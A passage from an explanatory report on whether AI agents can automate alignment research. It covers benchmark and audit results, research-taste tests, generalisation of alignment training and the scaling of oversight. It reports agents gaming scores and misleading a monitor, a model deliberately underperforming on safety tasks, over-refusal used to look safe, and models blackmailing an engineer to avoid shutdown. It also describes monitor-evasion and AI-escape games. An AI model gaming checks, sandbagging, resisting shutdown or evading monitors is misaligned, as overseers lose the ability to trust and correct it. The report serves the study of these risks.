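Chen and colleagues used the held-out tests to help choose which methods to study further, so they needed another test that hadn't influenced the choice. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model talks to the model being tested in invented situations meant to draw out bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Models trained with the selected methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

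The improvement could be much smaller than the benchmarks suggested. On the deception benchmarks, the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in the main run. In three-turn audits, the winning method reduced the deception rating from 7.5 to about 5.7, which closes only about 28 per cent of the gap if a rating of 1 counts as perfect. The two scales are not equivalent, since an auditor that actively seeks bad behaviour is a harder test, but a model rated 5.7 still deceives people under pressure. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which closes about 86 per cent of the gap.

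Higher benchmark scores also stopped predicting better audit results. On deception, a method ranked in the middle of those the agents produced did as well in the audits as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of these two failures, so they cannot tell whether the benefit levels off. If it does, much of the agents' later work improved the score without making the model noticeably safer.

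The fixes also lowered instruction-following scores in all ten of the main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly worsened a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow precise instructions, but because of the sample sizes, this check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, while the latest version of the paper says only that they largely preserved them.

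The selected methods also remained effective when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. In separate week-long runs, agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once by working directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using Petri ratings as the score. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72-billion-parameter model.

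In those runs, a model could look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. Of the 73 models they rejected in the 32-billion-parameter run, 69 failed this check. One of those 69 scored more than twice as high on safety as the best model that passed. Without the check, the agents would have seemed to achieve far more, but the resulting model would have been less useful.

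The trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. It contained about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training.

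That ratio compares two different jobs. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, while Anthropic's own training had to prepare a model for public release, including in ways the audit did not cover. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was training, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The trial is a promising example of one model helping to train a slightly better one, but it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the alignment training.

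### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 people. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on at least one of the ten failures. The proposals covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that proposal.

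The people were at a serious disadvantage. They had up to eight hours to design a method but could not see how it scored and revise it. The agents could do so repeatedly, and their reported result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their advantage. The scoring was also hard on untested ideas, because a proposal got zero if it failed to improve a single benchmark or failed the capability check. On three of the seven failures, every human proposal scored zero.

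In Anthropic's results on deception, the size of the agents' advantage depended heavily on which human proposals they were compared with. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, against 20 per cent for the average of six human proposals. But the agents' best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The central idea of both was to train the model towards its own honest answers so that pressure would not change what it said. The agents' version added paired examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

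The agents' advantage therefore seems to come largely from being able to test and adjust ideas quickly. Their methods rarely differed much from published work. On sycophancy, for instance, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Giving agents a human proposal as a starting point did not improve their results, but all of them had already read the human research literature, so this does not show that they could do without human ideas.

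Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison direct. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The cost makes this attractive, since an agent used about $4 of model time an hour, excluding the chips used for training, while each researcher received $150. A fairer comparison would give people the same scoring system and let them revise their methods, but running it on the same scale would be expensive.

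### Cheating in the August experiment

Chen and colleagues changed the scoring in ways that blocked several of the tricks from April. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before knowing its result. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before it ran and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

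After the runs, another monitoring system searched the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would improve its score. Other agents had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

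The true rate could be higher, because 2.4 per cent counts only the cheating that the monitoring caught. Anthropic thinks the monitoring caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not. The agents were also not trying very hard to hide their cheating.

### What these experiments leave untested

Both experiments gave agents a well-defined problem and a score that people had designed. The agents mostly trained small models, so they could learn within an hour or two whether an idea had worked. Under those conditions, agents can already do a useful part of alignment research at low cost. The best evidence is that many of the August methods worked in audits that nobody had used to select them.

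Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have nothing to optimise against. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research for this reason. They did not test whether their fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model might undergo before release.

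People also decided what the scores should measure. They selected the ten failures, read examples to check that each benchmark tested the right behaviour, and anticipated that models might refuse too much. When Wen and colleagues missed a shortcut, their agents exploited it. Neither experiment tested whether an agent could design the scoring or notice that a good score was misleading.

Neither experiment asked agents to produce an overall safety assessment, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as the final output of an automated alignment programme. On deception, for example, the agents' methods closed 82 per cent of the gap on one set of tests and about 28 per cent on another. An assessor would have to decide what to conclude from the two figures together about how the model will behave in use.

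## How good are AI systems at research judgement that cannot be scored?

An assessor needs judgement to decide what the two deception figures mean together, and no program can score the answer. Researchers often call this ability "research taste". It covers decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem to work on, which experiment to run next and what to conclude from conflicting evidence. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which a researcher needs to choose what to work on, from tactical taste, which they need to work out how to do it.

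Automation helps less when research judgement is poor, because agents can put as much work into a useless project as into a valuable one. Suppose one research direction in ten would make the next system safer. A developer that picked directions at random would waste nine-tenths of its agents' work, while one that picked well half the time would get five times as much useful work from the same agents. Misreading evidence can be worse than picking a poor project, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe system even when the experiments were sound.

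When a problem has a score, researchers can measure taste without asking for anyone's opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI development. The model decided which experiments to run and a separate coding agent carried them out, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Sherburn then compared how much computing the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 came top, using its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost.

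However, Opus 5.5 did not have to choose the problems, and it could see how each experiment turned out. Nobody gets that kind of feedback when choosing a safety project. To find out whether a proposal was good, people would have to carry it out and then learn whether it made some future, more capable system safer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses the opinions of experienced researchers as the reference and looks for cases where they agree.

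### How TASTE works

A model taking the TASTE test sees two proposals for AI safety experiments and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for four-month fellowships. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have prompted it. One question was why defences against hidden malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team dropped questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of its own, and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote dozens of new proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection left three per question, or 135 in all.

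Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four judging those for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (what a typical chatbot would write) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher might write) and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs on each question never spoke to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

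Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. After the discussions, a researcher's strongly held preferences matched those of the other pair 68 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower with either the discussions or the confidence filter alone. Strongly held preferences from before the discussions matched 59 per cent of the time, and preferences of all confidence levels from after the discussions matched only 49 per cent. The filter left only 65 of 353 comparisons.

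For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while being strongly confident about both. The two proposals in a pair could come from different questions. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, because one popular proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that the one researcher scored higher.

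To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the benchmark's answer 77 per cent of the time. The two scores often came from different people, one of whom might have been a harsher marker. In the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

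### How the models did

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60 per cent, which is only just better than guessing. The other models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none did clearly better or worse than guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at working as agents. Their results count against the hope that this kind of judgement will improve automatically as models become more generally capable. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when set to think briefly and 60 per cent at its highest setting. No other model improved with more thinking in both of the formats Baig and colleagues tried.

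Models made two kinds of error that have little to do with the quality of the research. Some models' probabilities shifted by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question. Like the researchers, they were instructed not to focus on this, but 42 per cent of their explanations relied on it when both proposals came from the same question.

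Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have got only about 23 per cent of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Part of the gap between models and people therefore seems to come from models following the prompt too closely, which developers could perhaps train away.

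### Did anyone have enough time?

One reader of the TASTE results objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to give a considered opinion. Each researcher had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in all. Fable 5 wrote at most a few thousand words of reasoning about a pair and could not search the web.

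The recorded discussions give this objection some support. In 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these. It would have helped less with the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, or the 21 per cent that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

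Another reader pointed out that the researchers had talked to a colleague and revised their scores, while the models had not. One author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores. He doubted that a scripted debate between models would help much, because a good reasoning model should make better use of the same amount of thinking on its own. That may be true of Fable 5, but the other models gained little from thinking longer, so a debate between models is still worth trying.

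Fable 5's 60 per cent does not show that the model did better than the researchers, whose initial figure was 53 per cent. The researchers' figure includes many pairs of nearly equal quality, while the benchmark contains only pairs that at least one person thought were far apart.

### What other tests of taste capture

In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations instead of asking experts. They then gave models pairs of short project descriptions and asked which project was better. The leading models of late 2025 were all about equally bad at predicting the ranking, even when told that citations were all that mattered.

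Citations partly reflect how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. Every paper in the set had also been published and cited at least 20 times, so a model got no credit for recognising an idea that would fail. Mahajan and colleagues call their proxy flawed and do not know whether people would do any better than the models. A high score would mainly show that a model could predict what becomes popular in capabilities research.

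In July 2026, two researchers tested models on four recent alignment papers. They showed the models only each paper's main finding and gave them up to 64 attempts to guess the other experiments. Another model judged whether a guess matched a hidden experiment, and gave credit even if the guess predicted the opposite result. Fable 5 found on average 4.2 of the 8 hidden claims in one paper but only 1.5 of 7 in another. The older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well or better on all four papers.

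This test measures how closely a model's ideas resemble what one team did. A researcher building a similar test objected that authors often have many reasonable ways to continue, so a model can propose an excellent experiment and receive no credit. Five of the seven hidden claims in the hardest paper concerned a single training technique, so a model that didn't propose it could find at most two. But revealing one of the five did not help models much in finding the others, so guessing the topic was not the only difficulty.

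*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with whole research communities instead of single teams. Models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the paper compares with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Comparing with a whole community is fairer to a model with an unusual idea, but the model would still get no credit for a direction that everybody wrongly neglected.

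It might be better to judge research suggestions by hindsight than by popularity. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, describes a test in which Claude models saw the record of a research project up to the point where it took a detour, and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which knew how the project had ended, compared the suggestion with what the human had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.7's suggestions half the time and Claude Mythos's 60 per cent of the time. These figures look much better for the models, but the human decisions were probably worse than usual because they came just before a detour.

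Alignment researchers have no large general benchmark for their own field. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls for one, so that they would know which tasks they could delegate and to which models. The benchmark, which nobody has built yet, would consist of tasks with a numerical result that is easy to check, such as finding a fault that someone has planted in a model. frmsaul says that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A high score would show that a model could take over many experiments, but not that it could decide which ones to run.

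Companies may train their models on tests like these, and nobody knows how far the resulting skill would extend to research that cannot be scored. A TASTE co-author thinks that training on scored research will happen anyway. He suspects that practice on one hard-to-judge task does not transfer easily to others, because if it did, models would already be much better at them.

### Do models lack judgement, or do the labels record fashion?

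A low score on TASTE could mean that models are poor judges of research, or that the researchers' preferences are a poor guide to which research is good.

Tests in other fields support the first explanation. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The same division appears between TasteVal, where the problem is fixed, and TASTE, where the choice of problem is a large part of what the researchers judged.

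Models that do well on benchmarks can also disappoint in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two lead Epoch's index of general capability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is an impression from using the model, but it fits the errors on TASTE, where models answered the wrong question about the proposals.

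A model might also have better judgement than it shows. frmsaul notes that OpenAI caught an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

One reason to favour the second explanation is that the researchers agreed so little with each other. They disagreed most often about what would happen in experiments that nobody had run, and on such questions the benchmark counts the answer of whoever felt sure as correct. All ten came from one research centre and one fellowship programme, so they may share assumptions that other safety researchers would reject.

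Agreement between people is also different from accuracy. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that every researcher finds it with probability *a*, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². To agree 77 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 87 per cent of the time. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief, they will agree on wrong answers too, and could reach 77 per cent agreement with much lower accuracy. A model scored against their answers would lose marks for choosing correctly on those pairs.

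The preferences cannot be pure noise, because researchers who had never discussed the proposals with one another agreed on most of the final pairs. Fable 5's improvement with more thinking is further evidence of this. The most likely explanation is that models are poor at predicting what careful researchers prefer, partly because of habits that developers could correct, and that those preferences are also an uncertain guide to which projects would make AI safer.

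Neither explanation gives a developer much reason to let agents choose the research. If the labels are good, current models choose badly, and if they are poor, even a score of 77 per cent would show only that a model's choices matched the researchers' views. Such a model could still give researchers quick feedback on their drafts, but it would not protect against a mistake that the whole field was making.

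### Can many attempts replace judgement?

Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need much taste if they can make enough different attempts. In their April experiment, the agents could try many methods and use the score to find which ones worked. An expert might have picked a good method sooner, but the agents were cheap enough that this didn't matter.

When research proposals cannot be scored, somebody still has to choose among them. Suppose a model writes eight proposals, one of them clearly the best, and a judge compares them two at a time in a knockout. The best proposal has to win three comparisons. A judge who is right 77 per cent of the time will choose it in 46 per cent of such contests, and a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will choose it in 22 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random pick. With 64 proposals, the best one is probably better, but it has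 to win six comparisons, so the two judges' chances of choosing it fall to 21 and 5 per cent.

People could judge proposals, but slowly. In the TASTE study, four researchers each spent about ten minutes on every proposal. At that rate, 10,000 proposals would take a combined 6,700 hours or so, more than three years of full-time work for one person, and the researchers would still disagree about many of them.

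More attempts also help only if they really differ from each other. In the July test, seven models together found all eight hidden claims in the easiest paper within 16 attempts each. In the hardest paper, they found two of the seven hidden claims within 16 attempts each and no more after 64. Each model kept producing ideas, but none of those ideas led to the other five claims.

The suggestion fails most clearly for the overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that every such assessment ends in a single decision about one model. A developer can average assessments from a thousand agents, which would cancel out some of their random errors. But if the agents are copies of one model, they may all misread the evidence in the same way, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

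## Why might success with weaker systems not carry over?

By the time a developer considers relying on research agents, it will have many results from trials on small models, older models and problems with known answers. Those results help only if they predict how well the agents will do in real use. Four things change between a trial and real use, and developers can safely vary only some of them in advance.

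### What changes between a trial and real use

| What changes | In a typical trial | In real use | Can developers vary it safely beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the researcher | Today's agents | Each later generation of agents | Yes, up to the best agent they have |
| Capability of the target (the system that needs aligning) | Small or older models | A successor more capable than the researcher | Partly, by pairing a weak researcher with a stronger target |
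| How easily people can check the work | A program computes a score | People must judge what the evidence implies | Partly, by hiding known answers from the judges |
| Cost of an error | A wasted training run | Possibly a catastrophe | No, they can only simulate it |

The researcher's capability is the easiest to vary, because a developer can give several generations of agents the same task and compare the results. The developer still has to guess whether the trend will continue. A developer can also test the effect of a capability gap by pairing a weak researcher with a stronger target, but people can still study both of those systems fairly easily.

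Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than people. These systems often write down what they intend to do, or deceive people in obvious ways, so their misbehaviour is easy to catch. Newer models are becoming harder to monitor this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that detects misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning could therefore pass every test on older models but miss more misbehaviour in newer ones.

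Checking the work also gets harder as systems become more capable. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, which take longer to understand. A more capable target model also has more ways to misbehave, and each needs a test. Developers can simulate this difficulty by using questions with known answers and withholding the answers from whoever judges the work. But these questions may be easier than ones that nobody can answer, since someone has already solved them.

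The harm an error could cause is the one condition that developers cannot reproduce. In capabilities research, a team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. Alignment researchers cannot safely do the same, because they would have to give a model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does.

All four conditions change at once, so testing changes one at a time may not be enough. Agents might do well on a stronger target when a program scores their work, and on a weak target without a score. Neither trial would show how well they do on a stronger target without a score, which is the case that matters.

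### The three claims behind a proxy

If people cannot judge the work they want from an agent, they can train it on a related task that they can judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must design experiments to reveal whether a model is being honest. Its developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. Both tasks seem to need an understanding of what drives a model's behaviour, so skill at one might bring skill at the other. Strictly, this plan depends on three claims:

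- An agent that does well on the proxy also does well on the true task.
- This link between the two tasks survives the change from training to real use.
- The agent's performance itself survives that change.

In the honesty example, the link might never have existed. An agent could learn to predict test results from quirks in how people write the tests, which would not help it design better ones. Or the link might hold for today's models and break later, because a more capable model recognises the tests and behaves differently in them. The agent's predictions about the tests would still be right, but they would no longer indicate whether the model was honest. Finally, the agent might predict badly for an unfamiliar kind of model.

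The scores measure only performance on the proxy, so the agent keeps scoring well even if that performance stops predicting how well it does the true task.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about whether the proxy was a good one to begin with than about the change from training to use. Developers can keep training an agent on data from its actual work, which narrows the difference between the two settings and should help to maintain performance. This does less to make the proxy match the true task, because somebody has to grade the new data, and if people cannot judge the true task they will have to grade the proxy again.

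Developers could justify using a proxy if they understood generalisation (how training in one setting affects behaviour in another) well enough to predict what an agent will learn. Alternatively, they could find ways to judge the true task, at least often enough to check the proxy against it. If they can do neither, the proxy is no better than the tests behind it, and an agent that perfectly predicts the results of flawed honesty tests will reproduce their errors.

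### Generalising without room for mistakes

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) considers the most serious version of this problem and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point people will give an AI system real opportunities to take control, and will rely on it not to take them. They cannot check this beforehand, because a realistic check would have to offer a real opportunity. They have to infer how the system will behave from how it behaves in situations that are safe to test, and if they are wrong they may not get another try.

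He doesn't think this alone makes the task hopeless. People are often confident that a close friend would not kill them, even though the friend has never had an easy opportunity. Engineers landed people on the moon without first practising a crewed landing there. And an AI system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one.

The moon landing is an encouraging comparison up to a point. Engineers could use well-tested physics to work out how equipment they had tried on Earth and in orbit would behave near the moon. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how training generalises. They also face difficulties that Carlsmith lists separately:

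- People may misjudge the AI's behaviour even in safe situations, and so reward it for lying or cheating.
- They may recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away, as with jailbreaks, which still work on systems that could refuse.
- Some safe situations are out of reach. Nobody can yet test how a system would behave if it were much more intelligent, and tasks that take months give too few examples to train on.
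- The AI may actively work against the tests.
- People do not understand the AI's internal processes well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

A flawed training signal does not necessarily lead to disaster, because an AI that sometimes cheats on its tasks might not try to seize power. How particular flaws generalise is an open scientific question, and Carlsmith is hopeful about studying it by experiment. Researchers can put an AI through an enormous number of safe situations, change one detail at a time and repeat the tests after each change in training, which psychologists cannot do with people. They can also imitate the move from safe to dangerous situations by training a model in one set of safe situations and testing it in another set that differs from the first in a similar way.

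However, as AI becomes more capable, there are fewer situations in which developers can safely experiment with it. A system that is very good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to, and one that is very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on an ordinary computer network. Developers can therefore experiment most freely on the systems that pose the least risk.

Carlsmith writes about whether an AI behaves safely, but an agent's research judgement raises a similar problem. If an agent concludes that its successor is safe, the first full test of that conclusion comes when the developer acts on it.

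### How far alignment training has carried over

The alignment training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models did not carry over from chat to situations where the models used tools. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting. In 2025, researchers gave tools to models from several companies and put them in fictional dilemmas. Some of the models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that the chat training did not cover such situations, and that the model fell back on what its original training text had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

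Kutasov and colleagues compared ways to fix this. They tested Sonnet 4 on three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to these, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

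The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these chats produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also made the model behave better in a separate, broader automated audit, while training on test-like dilemmas did not.

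Anthropic saw a similar pattern in models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate there fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

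The two kinds of training looked equally good on the dilemma scores alone. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The risk is greater for agents whose whole task is to raise a score, as the single-benchmark runs in Anthropic's August experiment showed.

The advice data is the best evidence that success can carry over, because advising a user in a chat is quite different from acting alone with tools. But the result depended on how the researchers made the data. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The researchers say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. They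 learned what carried over by using tests they had kept separate from training, and developers cannot run such tests for situations too dangerous to stage.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target such situations. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). That is encouraging, but the later training was also meant to make the model less harmful. Training for commercial tasks, without that aim, would be a harder test.

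Whether training carries over also depends on the model that receives it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. A research agent might therefore find a method that works on Agent N but fails on Agent N+1 only because their earlier training differed.

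Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on several unrelated alignment tests. They succeeded with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts telling it to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right, the weaker effect is partly because the newer models already behaved better before the training. Even so, a team that had tried only GPT-OSS-20B would have expected much larger improvements on other models than the method produced.

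Lindsey's December update is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which some training carried over widely and some hardly at all. Together, the two reports suggest that broad transfer is possible but that researchers cannot yet reliably predict when it will occur.

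None of these experiments shows what happens with much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has since used the methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if good behaviour today depends on people being able to see and correct bad behaviour.

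### What weak-to-strong experiments imitate

The experiments above test whether a model's good behaviour carries over. Weak-to-strong experiments test whether a supervisor can teach a system more capable than itself. In one, Wen and colleagues used a small model's labels to train a larger one. Such experiments safely reproduce the gap between supervisor and target, because people can check both models. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let developers move on to problems that no program can score.

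The analogy between a small model and a human supervisor is weakest in the kind of mistakes each makes. If a teacher mislabels a random fifth of the examples, a student that sees many similar examples can still learn the right pattern, because most of the labels are correct. But if the teacher mislabels every example of one kind, more examples only reinforce the mistake. People make systematic mistakes like this on tasks that are hard to supervise. A small model makes systematic mistakes too, but they may not resemble those of a human expert judging unfamiliar research.

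The student also has an advantage that a future system may lack, because the weak labels only need to draw out what the student already learned from human writing. No human text says whether a new kind of AI system is safe. A more capable system might work that out, but people could not rely on imperfect labels to draw out something the system had never learned.

Researchers also use correct labels to choose between methods, and a developer supervising a superhuman system would not have those labels. The methods may also depend on the models that researchers used to find them. Wen and colleagues write that their agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular datasets and models, so the ideas transfer only where those features appear again.

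The experiments are still useful despite these differences. A method that cannot cope with a small model's mistakes is unlikely to cope with people's, so the experiments can rule out methods with little effort. They are weaker evidence that a successful method will keep working. Researchers could strengthen that evidence by giving the teacher the kinds of mistakes that people make and by using topics the student knows little about.

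### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent who tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right without seeing the text they are arguing about. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, while a third model narrates what happens.

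Every model received an Elo rating, as chess players do, for each role in each game. The ratings predict the overseer's chance of winning:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rose with general capability, which they measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected skill to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise, and level off once extra ability no longer helped. Skill at a simple counting game with a known best strategy followed this pattern.

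The table gives estimates for an overseer with a general rating 400 points below that of the system it ultimately has to oversee. On this scale, a 400-point gap means the stronger model would win about ten in eleven comparisons.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Who gained more from greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | The overseers |
| Debate | 51.7%, where guessing gives about 50% | The overseer; the debaters' skill stayed flat |
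| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | The opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The overseer; the opponent's skill stayed mostly flat |

The 51.7 per cent for Debate is hardly better than chance, although it is much higher than the other figures. In general, the estimates fall further as the opponent gets stronger. The results for Backdoor Code are less alarming than they look, because more capable models were better mainly at planting faults that worked. The reviewer was no more likely to miss a working fault if a more capable model had written it.

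These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. For example, take a game in which skill rises point for point with general capability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable. If the target is 400 points more capable than the overseer, that advantage is cancelled and a single check succeeds half the time. With two equal steps, each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. The chance that every check succeeds falls to 56 per cent with three steps and 52 per cent with four.

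If the overseer has no advantage at equal capability, oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time with one step and 6 per cent with two. Small steps therefore help only when overseeing is already easier than evading oversight, at least if both sides gain equally from greater capability. Bowkis and colleagues' chain of agents relies on small steps, but the calculation suggests that developers also need checks that favour the overseer, and that these matter more than the number of steps.

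The percentages come from fitted lines, simple games and early-2025 models that followed instructions to misbehave, and Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, so the figures are not forecasts for alignment research. The overseers also faced opponents who were trying to beat them, and an agent's honest mistakes might be easier to find than the games suggest. The more useful result is that the effect of a capability gap differs greatly between kinds of oversight, so a developer would have to measure it for the kind it plans to use.

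### Errors across generations

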